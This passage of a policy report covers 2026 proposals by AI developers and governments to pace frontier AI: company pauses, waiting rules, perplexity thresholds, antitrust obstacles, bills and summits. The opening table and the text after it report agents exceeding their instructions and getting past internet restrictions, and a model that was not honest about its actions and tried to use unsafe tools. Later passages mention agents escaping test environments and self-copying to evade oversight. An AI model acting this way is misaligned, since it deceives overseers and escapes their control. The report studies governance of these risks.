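| July | Stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks | The Hugging Face breach |
| August | Kept its largest planned run on hold and much of the work on Astra suspended | Doubts about how the models would behave, and Astra's possible hacking ability |
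| Late September | Paused training and evaluation of its most capable models | Agents that exceeded their instructions on government websites and got past internet restrictions |
| 28 September | Cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Signs of deception, and a tendency to act without permission |

The last item was a separate decision about a different model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, who leads OpenAI's safety systems team, told The Wall Street Journal that the model was not always honest about what it had done. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* says it also tried to use outside tools that might be unsafe. OpenAI hoped to train the same base model further and use it in later versions.

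These pauses show that a leading developer can stop some of its work without a common rule. They are weaker evidence that a developer will make a large sacrifice to do so. According to the Chinese financial outlet Yicai (2026), Altman wrote in August that he still expected to release new models soon and that the pause would mainly affect later ones. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra less than a month before it cancelled the next version. Altman described the cancellation as part of the normal course of business, saying customers would not have liked the model either.

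OpenAI also decides when each pause ends. The company said in September that it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and that it expected to pause again as other problems emerged. It gave no threshold that outsiders could check. Yicai quotes sceptics who saw the August announcement as fashionable marketing, and others who feared that companies would start citing safety to explain disappointing training runs. There is no good evidence that OpenAI did this, but outsiders could not easily have detected it.

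The precautions themselves use computing power that could go to research. OpenAI's new monitoring is meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of suspicious activity, and the company estimates that it takes extra computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored work uses. A developer that does this alone has less left for research than a rival with the same number of chips, a disadvantage that would disappear if every developer did it.

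Google continued to release models. It published *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* in October, a month after Hassabis had backed Amodei. Google had disclosed its own break-ins by then, so it knew the problem was not confined to OpenAI. Its behaviour was consistent with Hassabis's January position of stopping if everyone else did.

### How much the embedded evaluators can see

Anthropic agreed in October to let METR assess its models and safety practices. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the promise of employee-like access "has not entirely survived contact with reality". He credits the companies with doing good things but says they are withholding some access, because even a company with nothing embarrassing to hide has intellectual property to protect.

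Anthropic redacted parts of METR's report out of the same concern. Restricting access also guards against the risk that an evaluator who moves between companies could unintentionally carry secrets from one to another.

Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution also questioned whether the auditors would be independent. She told the Associated Press that until the companies decide on and publish their commitments, having auditors would be a "voluntarily-provided, company-controlled" move. Other critics asked who would write the standards. If Anthropic and OpenAI each negotiate different access with different evaluators, a reader comparing the two reports can't tell whether one company is safer or just gave its evaluators less access.

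Amodei wrote in November that the White House accord had advocated similar steps across the industry, though it did so only loosely. A company could satisfy the accord by hiring an auditor to inspect its controls occasionally, whereas embedded evaluators would be present while it trained its models.

### Anthropic's delay and its 14-day rule

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off initial training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. He wrote that no incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if he was not satisfied with progress on safety by January. Anthropic had also delayed full internal use of one frontier model and paused general release of new ones.

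Anthropic used the delay to move technical staff to security and alignment, and to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company was also setting up computing systems to better protect its models from theft. The number of fixes is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the problems were, but it suggests that a delay can improve security enough to be worthwhile.

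Anthropic also committed to wait 14 days after finishing a new frontier model before using it to improve the capabilities of future models. This rule is the closest any of the companies came to adopting a speed limit in 2026, and it applies directly to recursive self-improvement. The wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommended for the whole industry in the same essay, though he said Anthropic might lengthen it.

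How much the difference matters depends on how often a company builds a stronger model. Suppose it builds one every 90 days, and any wait adds its full length to that cycle. The last column starts from METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about 1.9 times as fast as before.

| Wait before using the new model | Length of cycle | Progress compared with the old rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90 days | 1.9 times |
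| 14 days | 104 days | 1.6 times |
| 60 days | 150 days | 1.1 times |
| 90 days | 180 days | 0.95 times |

On these assumptions, a wait of 60 to 90 days would cancel most or all of the recent acceleration, and a 14-day wait would remove about a quarter of it. The real effect would be smaller in every row, because staff can keep working with the previous model's help during the wait and prepare experiments to run the day it ends. But Amodei claimed only that a short wait would stop a new model from immediately starting work on its successor, and 14 days is enough for that.

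The rule is also unilateral, so if OpenAI and Google let their newest models start work at once, Anthropic loses two weeks to them with every generation. Anthropic will be most tempted to shorten the wait when a rival is close behind, which is also when the race is most dangerous.

### OpenAI's proposal for a shared measure

A few hours after Amodei published his plan, OpenAI published its own, *People must remain in control of the future*. In it, Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how far AI can surpass people. The limits would rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. To pass each capability threshold, a developer would have to show that it had good enough safeguards. For the first, it would have to show that people could still monitor what the model was doing.

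Altman and Brockman cited their own September pause as the reason for a common standard. The pause had come "at a real competitive cost", and they complained of making important safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". Their situation was close to an assurance game. OpenAI had answered Anthropic in June by deferring to governments, but by November its experience had brought it much closer to Anthropic's view that companies need to be able to check on one another.

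The measure it proposed is perplexity, which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had put forward on 22 November, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives a probability to each possible next token. If it gave the tokens that actually came next probabilities of p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, its perplexity is

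(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n).

A model that gave two successive tokens probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 has a perplexity of (1/16)^(−1/2), or 4. On average, it was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better, and a perfect predictor would score 1.

Perplexity is useful as a trigger because it changes fairly smoothly as models improve and can measure progress for longer than a set of tasks, which eventually becomes too easy. But Pachocki conceded that perplexity is difficult to compare between companies, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. One reason is that companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models each give a whole passage a probability of 1/256. If the first splits it into four tokens, its perplexity is 4. If the second splits it into eight, its perplexity is 2,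 although the models predict the passage equally well. Evaluators can correct for this by scoring per character, but they would also have to agree on the text and make sure that no model had seen it in training.

Pachocki also acknowledged that perplexity misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A company could avoid crossing a perplexity threshold while using such techniques to make its models much more capable, which is presumably why OpenAI wants other evaluations too. OpenAI published its own perplexity figures despite their commercial sensitivity, but they come from its internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. It did not say where the first threshold should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that crossed it without permission.

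Amodei welcomed the perplexity measure as a step towards a common metric. The two plans of 30 November differ mainly in who would be in charge. OpenAI proposed that developers agree on standards and gave governments no specific role. But Amodei outlined legislation because, he wrote, nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

### Where companies have acted together

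Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to create a safety standards body, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by early 2027, according to Mowshowitz's post on GPT-6.1 Astra. If it succeeds, it could supply the common tests that the White House accord lacks. The three companies do not include Meta or xAI, whose restraint the other developers would probably find hardest to trust.

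Mowshowitz also suggested a simpler arrangement that would need no institution. After OpenAI cancelled its release, he wanted Anthropic to respond by releasing no new model at its highest levels until about the end of the year, unless OpenAI released its next major model or another company caught up. Releases are public, so each company would know at once if the other had ended the arrangement. But it would cover only releases, so both could keep training stronger models in private. Anthropic had paused general releases by the end of November, though it had released updated Mythos and Fable models in the preceding months.

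The clearest case of joint restraint was on a much narrower subject, cryptography, the mathematics that protects private communications and payments. Anthropic and OpenAI had each found weaknesses in it and told the US government about them. The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause this research. On 5 December the companies published the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. They announced no pause, but said they had restricted access to their findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks.

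This agreement was probably easier to reach than one on the pace of AI in general. Only two companies were involved, and both could say exactly what they were restricting. Neither depends on selling new ways to break codes, so neither gave up much revenue. A government agency had also asked them to act, whereas the president had told the industry not to slow down. The statement shows that close rivals can coordinate on a specific danger, but it shows little about whether they would do so at the expense of their main product.

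### Investors, spending and small leads

Developers that slow down must still pay for what they have already ordered. Anthropic had about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, so the commitments equal about 13 years of sales at that rate. Anthropic can meet them only if it keeps growing quickly, and better models are its main way to grow.

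OpenAI's position was weaker when it announced its first slowdown. Yicai reported that its revenue had risen from $5.7 billion in the first quarter to $6.7 billion in the second, while its operating loss had grown from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion. Its costs had therefore risen by about $4 billion. Some shareholders were disappointed that it was not catching up with Anthropic, which had earned over $11.5 billion in the second quarter.

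Both companies also needed outside money. In late September OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, and xAI had recently raised $20 billion. Anthropic went public on 19 November and raised $81 billion, the largest such offering on record. Anthropic was worth $2 trillion on its first day of trading and around $1.3 trillion by the end of the month.

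Altman said OpenAI would delay its share offering until it could "make confident safety decisions". This suggests he thought public shareholders would make those decisions harder, though OpenAI's losses may also have made it a bad time to sell shares. Anthropic went ahead with its offering, but warned investors in its prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

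Lost sales are probably the smaller part of the pressure. By the end of July, Anthropic was earning revenue at a rate of $65 billion a year, or about $7.5 billion every six weeks. If its next model would raise sales by a fifth, a six-week delay would cost it roughly $1.5 billion. Its market value fell by $700 billion in less than two weeks for reasons unrelated to a delay. Executives therefore have much more to fear from investors deciding that the company is losing the race than from sales lost during a delay. Gan's model supports the same conclusion.

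Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day Amodei announced the delay. One morning's prices are weak evidence, especially for a stock that had recently fallen below its offering price, but they don't support the idea that markets will always penalise caution. Investors may have been reassured by how short the delay was, or they may value a company that seems less likely to cause a disaster. Nick Reese, a former Department of Homeland Security official, would like success in AI to resemble success for airlines, which customers judge on whether they are punctual and avoid crashes.

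The larger a developer's lead, the longer it can wait without being overtaken. Estimates mentioned in earlier debates put the weaker American developers two to five months behind the leaders, and the nearest Chinese company about six months behind. If rivals kept their pace, a six-week delay would use up about 70% of a two-month lead but less than 30% of a five-month one. A developer could probably delay once by that much and stay in first place, but it could not do so several times, so a company that slows repeatedly will eventually want its rivals to slow down too.

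### How the texts answer the five questions

By December, the companies had made the most progress on who should check compliance. Almost every proposal after the summer included outside evaluation, though nobody had shown that evaluators could compare the pace of two companies. The companies had made the least progress on what should happen after a breach. Amodei's November outline of legislation is the most complete of the texts because it relied on government powers that no company has. The answers in the other rows of the table are shorter, partly because some companies could bind only themselves and partly because some signatories would not have agreed to more.

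| Text | Whom does it bind? | What does it limit? | What starts and ends the limit? | Who checks? | What follows a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's essay, June | Anthropic, if several leading developers join | Development in general, by an unstated amount | Starts when others verifiably slow; end not specified | Each developer checks the others; method not specified | Not specified |
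| *Pacing the Frontier*, 28 July | Nobody | Nothing yet | Not specified | Requests tools for this | Not specified |
| Amodei's essay, 12 September | Anthropic for the first step; others if they or their governments agree | The rate of "unchecked" progress, with no figure | Not specified | Embedded evaluators | Left to governments |
| White House accord, 29 September | Six companies, voluntarily | Nothing on speed | No limit to start or end | An auditor that each company chooses | No penalty |
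| Amodei's outline of legislation, 30 November | Frontier developers, by law | Use of a much stronger model to build the next | Starts when the model is ready; ends after 60 to 90 days | Public agencies or licensed testers, and embedded evaluators | Government may block training or release |
| Anthropic's waiting rule, 30 November | Anthropic | Use of a new frontier model to improve later ones | Starts when the model is ready; ends after 14 days | Embedded evaluators, in principle | No penalty |
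| OpenAI's proposal, 30 November | Every frontier developer that agrees | Capability relative to people | Starts at thresholds not yet set; ends when safeguards are sufficient | Not specified | Not specified |

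## Antitrust law and proposals to bind every developer by statute

The agreements that AI companies reached in 2026 included almost nothing about how fast to develop AI. Commercial pressure is probably the main reason, but competition law is another. The more precisely rivals agree on how fast to improve their products, the more their agreement resembles a cartel. A government could avoid that problem by setting the limit itself, as some proposed federal laws would.

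### Why agreeing to slow down can be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements by the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But they condemn a few kinds "per se", without any weighing, because these almost always hurt customers. These include agreements to fix prices or restrict output.

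A pacing agreement could count as a restriction on output because customers would get better models later. *AI Pacing Agreements*, the law firm Holland & Knight's analysis of Amodei's September proposal, concludes that even a compelling safety reason would be unlikely to save an agreement that a court classified this way. The Supreme Court rejected a similar defence in 1978, when a society of engineers argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous work. The Court held that Congress had already chosen competition, so judges could not excuse an agreement on the grounds that competition was unsafe. A safety argument could therefore fail even under the rule of reason, because preventing a catastrophe is not obviously a benefit to competition.

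The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforce federal antitrust law, but state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can sue too. Private plaintiffs can collect three times their losses, so if a court found that a slowdown had cost customers $1 billion, the companies could owe $3 billion, even if federal officials had decided not to object.

Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, applied these rules to the four versions of coordinated pausing that Alaga and Schuett had proposed. A developer that pauses on its own runs little antitrust risk, because it has made no agreement with its rivals. Developers that sign a contract to pause together run a considerable risk that the agreement will be held per se illegal. Developers do not violate antitrust law by obeying a pause that the law requires.

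The mutual auditor is harder to classify, because one company's failed test would stop another company's work. Felstead thinks an independent auditor with objective tests might persuade a court to apply the rule of reason, as the Supreme Court did for college sports, where teams cannot play unless they agree on rules. But the comparison is weak, because AI companies can build models without any agreement. The college league also lost its case, even under the rule of reason.

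OpenAI's old promise to help a rival that was close to building artificial general intelligence had a similar problem. Felstead points out that OpenAI could lawfully decide on its own to stop competing, but helping the rival would presumably require the rival's consent, which could turn the promise into an unlawful agreement.

### From sharing warnings to agreeing on speed

Much of the public argument has treated all cooperation on safety as one thing, although the legal risk varies greatly.

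| What companies do together | Example | Legal risk in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Share safety information | One company tells the others how its agents escaped a closed test environment | Low, if they leave out prices, release dates and business plans |
| Set common standards | They agree on how to test whether a model can break into computer networks | Moderate, and higher if the standard shuts out smaller rivals or decides when products launch |
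| Agree on pace | They agree to wait 60 days before using a new model to build the next | High, because a court might condemn the agreement whatever its purpose |

Companies have the most legal support when they share warnings. In 2014 the two federal antitrust agencies said that exchanging technical information about cyberattacks was unlikely to break antitrust law, and in 2015 Congress explicitly exempted it. But Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* notes that the 2014 statement does not necessarily cover talks about the pace of development, capabilities or release dates. Felstead supports a draft law that would extend the cybersecurity exemption to information about the risks of frontier models.

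The National Cooperative Research and Production Act also gives some protection to companies that do research or write standards together. It guarantees that qualifying joint ventures and standards organisations are judged under the rule of reason, and lets them limit damages to the actual loss. However, it excludes agreements that restrict how members market or provide their products, so Felstead doubts that it covers a pause. He suggests amending it to allow pauses that are temporary, open to review and tied to a specific danger.

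A standard can also become a limit on pace. Suppose companies agree to stop training any model that can hack a power grid until it passes a certain alignment test. If nobody yet knows how to build a model that passes, the companies have agreed to a pause.

Holland & Knight advises that a court would look much more kindly on companies that jointly fund safety research while setting their own timelines. But that independence makes the arrangement a poor way to slow a race, because each company can speed up whenever it likes.

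### European law

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, explicitly including those that limit "technical development". It exempts some agreements that promote progress and give consumers a fair share of the benefit. Companies would find it hard to claim this exemption for an agreement meant to delay progress, though they could argue that safer progress is better for consumers.

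In *Pacing Frontier AI Models*, the competition lawyer Huijts distinguishes safety cooperation from coordination that limits output or protects established firms. He thinks companies could discuss common safety standards if they did so carefully and did not make it harder for newcomers to enter the market or grow. An American antitrust waiver would not protect companies from European enforcement, and Constantin (2026) writes in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that Europe "has nobody to ask" for one.

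European officials may not be sympathetic either. *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* (Perlman, 2026) reports that the EU's top competition enforcer sees rivalry between AI companies as a protection. In the models by Armstrong et al. and Bueno de Mesquita et al., more competitors generally make a race more dangerous. Both views could be right about different risks, since competition can stop one company from gaining too much power while pushing all of them to take less care.

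The EU already regulates frontier models. In *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* (2026), Constantin observes that much of what Amodei wants has been European law since August 2025. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to test them, reduce their risks and report serious incidents. But the Act generally leaves out internal research models and testing before release, Huijts finds, and the Hugging Face breach began in such testing.

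### Who is right about the waiver

In September Amodei wrote that the US government would "need to issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (quoted in *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, The Indian Express). Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, revealed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks, and said they needed no waiver to talk about it. David Sacks called the idea a cartel.

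Altman and Lehane are probably right about sharing safety information. Jonathan Kanter, who used to run the Justice Department's antitrust division, told an audience that legitimate safety cooperation needs no exemption because "the antitrust laws don't prohibit that kind of work". In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the antitrust lawyer Miller also thinks companies have more room for joint safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests.

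Amodei is right that agreeing on pace is different, but a waiver from the antitrust agencies would not be enough, because their promise not to sue wouldn't stop a customer from suing. For reliable protection, the companies would need an exemption from Congress. Another possibility is the Defense Production Act, which lets the president arrange voluntary agreements with industry for national defence and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims.

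Sacks is right that American law normally treats rivals who agree to restrict output as a cartel. But a cartel requires an agreement between rivals, and a company does not make one by delaying its own model, letting in evaluators, or obeying a limit Congress sets on the pace of AI development.

Officials have offered the companies little so far. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of firms that ask for new regulation and an antitrust exemption together, and later called the combination "moat-digging". Stanley Woodward, head of the antitrust division, was more open, saying any frontier developer with a concern "would get a meeting". Mondaq mentions reports that his department was considering new guidance. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported in October that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for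 a broad exemption so they could slow down together. By early December, there was no public sign of an exemption or new guidance.

Companies can ask the Justice Department how it would respond to a specific plan, but Felstead suspects they fear that the department will decline to answer and leave them more exposed than before. The antitrust agencies also withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. Those guidelines would not have helped much, because they presumed that a joint research project was lawful if at least three independent efforts could replace it, and there might not be three left at the frontier.

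### The lawsuit over the slowdown

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division, accusing them of agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs in *Buist v. Anthropic* want triple damages and an injunction. They argue that the companies made the agreement "in public", with Amodei's essay as the offer and Altman's reply as the acceptance. They have no leaked emails or secret witnesses, but they treat Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that he knew coordination might be illegal.

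The companies can argue with good reason that they never agreed on anything definite, since their leaders meant different things by slowing down. Courts don't normally infer an illegal agreement just because rivals behave alike. The plaintiffs would also struggle to show that customers had lost anything, since METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed.

This defence would weaken as the companies' plans improved, because a specific speed limit with inspections and penalties would make a much better safety agreement but also give the plaintiffs much better evidence. According to Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Collusion*, the plaintiffs argue that governments should set binding rules and answer to the public for them. They don't claim that the safety concerns are fake.

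### Three proposals for federal law

A statute would remove most of the antitrust problem and bind companies that refuse to cooperate. Only some of the main proposals would slow anyone down.

| | FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Amodei's five principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it would bind | Frontier developers, with duties that depend on their size | Developers of advanced AI | Companies at or near the frontier |
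| What triggers action | Development of a frontier model, or a serious incident | The law itself starts a pause | New training, internal use or release; a much stronger model; a capability threshold |
| Who decides | Licensed private verifiers, which the government oversees | Lawmakers, who must put federal rules in place before the pause ends | A qualified government agency |
| Effect on pace | No speed limit | A pause, and a permanent ban on superintelligence | A 60 to 90 day wait, and a power to block models |
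| Where it stands | In a House committee in September, awaiting a hearing | Introduced in September | An outline, not a bill |

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican with a graduate degree in AI, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. The bill's requirements include risk-management plans, independent audits and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). A Los Angeles Times column, *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026), called it the strongest federal regulation of AI proposed so far, but expressed doubt that Congress would pass it without weakening it.

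Under the act, private organisations would check whether a developer had adequately reduced the risk of catastrophe, and the government could revoke the licence of any whose work proved unreliable. This gives them a reason to be honest, but they may also have to compete for developers' business. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that developed this approach and supports the bill, wants the government to be able to demand improvements early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent".

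The bill has moved slowly. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on 17 September that it was with the House Energy and Commerce Committee. According to the report, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought Congress could combine the bill with related ones in time for a December vote. Eleven of those related bills had cleared another committee in July, but none had reached the House floor.

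A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further, permanently banning AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pausing the development of advanced AI until comprehensive federal rules are in place, according to Common Dreams. The pause could begin without anyone first testing how dangerous the AI was. When it would end is harder to predict, because Congress might take years to agree on the rules, or companies might press it to pass weak ones quickly so that they could resume development.

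Amodei's outline of 30 November is between the two. He had already asked in June for mandatory tests and a government power to block dangerous models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The five principles in his later outline are:

1. Companies must assess a frontier model's risks when they start to train it, when they start to use it internally and when they release it. They must also report serious incidents.
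2. Government agencies or licensed testers must test models and audit companies, and regulators may block training, internal use or release.
3. Every frontier company must let in embedded evaluators.
4. For an initial 60 to 90 days, a company must not use a much stronger model to help build later ones, except for safety work.
5. Regulators may block a model that passes a capability threshold unless its safety has improved to match.

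Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) explains that the responsible agency could extend the wait and that officials would need a clear procedure for blocking a model. For the fifth principle, Amodei prefers capability thresholds to a cap on computing power, and he suggests that an agency such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, could set them. But he proposes no values for the thresholds, as Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* points out, so the agency would have to choose them, which is the hardest part of the problem.

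The wait is the most specific of his principles, but a company could avoid it by improving its models in small steps. Suppose the law counted a model as "much stronger" if it scored 20% higher than its predecessor. A company could build four models, each scoring 10% higher than the last, and raise the score by 46% overall without ever waiting. An agency could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that had gone through the wait.

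The exception for safety work is harder to police. Better tools for finding a model's mistakes can make it both safer and more capable. Embedded evaluators could judge individual projects, but they would need to know exactly what each one was for.

### State laws and an industry standards body

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on frontier AI. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) compares all three, and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) explains the Illinois audits.

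| State | In force | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| California | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days |
| New York | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois | January 2027 | Similar duties to California's, plus annual independent audits from 2028 |

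Together, the three laws require developers to publish their plans, report accidents and pass audits, but none limits how fast a company may develop AI. They may still slow companies a little, because a company that must report an incident within three days has more reason to prevent it.

The federal package could stop states from going further. According to Saxena, the draft that the FRONTIER Act came from would override state laws on how companies build AI models for three years, unless Congress renewed the ban. States could still regulate how people use AI. A limit on pace would concern how companies build models, so states would probably lose the power to set one, and the federal law would not set one either. Trahan's office said the safety laws in all three states would become federal rules. The advocacy group ARI, in *the path for federal frontier ai governance*, wants states to keep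 their full authority until Congress passes a strong law.

Hassabis has proposed an industry standards body, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set one up by early 2027. Altman told his staff that the companies could not rely on the US government to lead it, according to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks*. Such a body could write common tests much sooner than Congress could, and with less legal risk than an agreement on the pace of development. But it could bind only companies that joined, and if it told its members when to stop training, it would again risk violating the Sherman Act. Its tests would be most useful if a later law required every frontier developer to pass them.

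### The danger of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Critics can make a strong case that this is happening here. The leading companies would help write the standards, and new competitors would then have to meet them. An audit costing $50 million a year would take less than 0.1% of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate, but 10% for a company with $500 million in sales. Limiting every company to the same pace of AI development would also tend to keep the leader ahead.

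The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* adds that the evaluators may not be independent. It reports that METR gets some of its funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder now works at Anthropic, and that Anthropic is paying another evaluator, Accenture, $1 billion over five years. A contract that large would give Accenture a reason not to upset Anthropic.

Some critics on the left fear that the industry will support a weak federal law to block stronger state ones. *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium* (Brennan, Kak and Myers West, 2025) warns of this and cites facial recognition in Washington state, where Microsoft supported a law with optional audits while many campaigners wanted to ban police from using the technology.

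Amodei's proposals partly answer this concern. He would exempt smaller companies, let states pass stricter laws and keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they followed the rules. A company that only wanted protection would probably ask for the opposite. A rule could also benefit Anthropic and still be justified, because the danger from AI does not depend on who would profit from reducing it.

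Charlie Bullock, of the legal research group LawAI, thinks Anthropic's lobbying is better evidence of its position on regulation than Amodei's essays. In a post that Common Dreams reproduced, he wrote that the company had supported only one federal bill. That bill, an October draft, would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of catastrophe. Bullock suggests that somebody write the strong bill Amodei describes and ask whether Anthropic supports it, because legislators would learn more from the answer than from another statement of principles.

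The government could also reduce the risk of capture by choosing the evaluators itself and paying them from a fee charged to every frontier developer. Rules with published criteria would improve on the present situation too. ARI complained in August that the Trump administration was regularly blocking the release of frontier models without saying what standard they had failed.

### The charge that the plans are too weak

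Other critics accept that the danger is real but doubt that Amodei's plan would contain it. Andrew Yoon, of the safety non-profit CivAI, said that "nothing he proposes would stop AI progress from dramatically accelerating". The plan prohibits full recursive self-improvement, but companies could get very close to it. A 60-day wait would delay each generation of models without limiting how much better each could be.

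Westover doubts that auditors can judge safety cases, and he and Nathan Sheffield, his colleague at the AI Futures Project, make the same objection to Amodei's plan. They warn that companies could carry on dangerously "with a stamp of approval". This is similar to the fear of capture, although the two groups of critics often want opposite things. If nobody can measure safety well, the companies are likely to have the most influence over what counts as safe.

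Mowshowitz supports most of the five principles but worries that companies could satisfy them only formally. He notes that Anthropic already has one safety document for California's law and another that it treats as its real policy. A less careful company could write a risk report that met every requirement but contained very little information for regulators.

Sanders and Casar would avoid many of these problems by stopping development first. Their bill would be easier to enforce than a speed limit but would give up more of AI's benefits. In Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, Dean Ball supports laws to keep people in control of AI development, but fears that broader restrictions would hold back medicine and economic growth and weaken the United States against its rivals. An American ban would not bind developers in China. Amodei raises this objection to a pause, but it also applies, to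 a smaller degree, to his own 60-to-90-day wait.

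## Summits, past agreements and how compliance could be checked between states

No single country's laws cover every frontier developer, so a common rule requires an agreement between governments. Governments have held four large summits on AI since 2023 and issued a declaration at each, but none of the declarations limits how fast anyone may develop AI.

### Four declarations

| Summit | Who endorsed the text | Who stayed out | Its most specific undertaking |
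|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union | No government that attended | Identify shared risks and support joint research on them |
| Seoul (ministers' statement), May 2024 | 27 countries and the European Union | China | Work on thresholds for severe risk before the next summit |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries and organisations, including China | The United States and the United Kingdom | Cooperate on making AI safe, inclusive and sustainable |
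| New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80 countries, including the United States, the United Kingdom and China | No leading AI power | Share tools and good practice voluntarily |

At Bletchley, governments agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and that their developers had a particular responsibility to test them. Six months later in Seoul, ministers came closest to agreeing on a trigger for action. They named some dangers, such as a model that helps terrorists make chemical weapons or copies itself to escape human oversight, and planned to work out at what point such risks become severe. China took part in the meeting but did not sign the ministers' statement, apparently without giving a public reason. Companies made their own promises at the same summit. The declaration from the later Paris summit contains no thresholds.

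Britain and the United States both refused to sign the Paris summit's statement, but they had almost opposite complaints. British officials thought the text lacked practical detail on global governance and didn't sufficiently address national security. US Vice President JD Vance warned the summit that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry. Both countries endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which is mostly about spreading AI's benefits and leaves participation voluntary. Even in New Delhi, White House adviser Michael Kratsios told delegates that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI.

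None of the declarations settles the five questions that a working agreement must answer. They bind no developer and set no limits, so there is no restriction to begin, lift or violate. Bletchley and Seoul encouraged governments to build their own capacity for testing models, which could later help with inspection. The number of supporters grew as the declarations' safety commitments weakened, although New Delhi's broader agenda would have attracted more countries anyway.

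### Amodei's ladder

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei suggested that the United States and its adversaries could start with something easier than a slowdown. The Los Angeles Times lists his four levels of agreement from most to least feasible.

| Level | What states would agree to | What a rival would need to check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons | Whether another country's models give that help |
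| 2 | Test models before release, perhaps through a global standards body | Whether the tests happened, and on the model the company released |
| 3 | Set a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement | How fast research is moving inside each company |
| 4 | Substantially limit the overall rate of AI development, or pause it | Whether anyone is secretly going faster |

The levels mostly rise with how much power a state thinks it would give up. No government gains much by helping terrorists make a virus, so it gives up little by agreeing to a ban. It would give up more by limiting the speed of AI development, but Amodei argues that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would sacrifice "relatively little strategic advantage". He compares such a limit to Cold War treaties that capped missiles and left each side able to deter the other. According to The Indian Express, he thinks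 a full pause is unlikely, mainly because compliance would be hard to verify.

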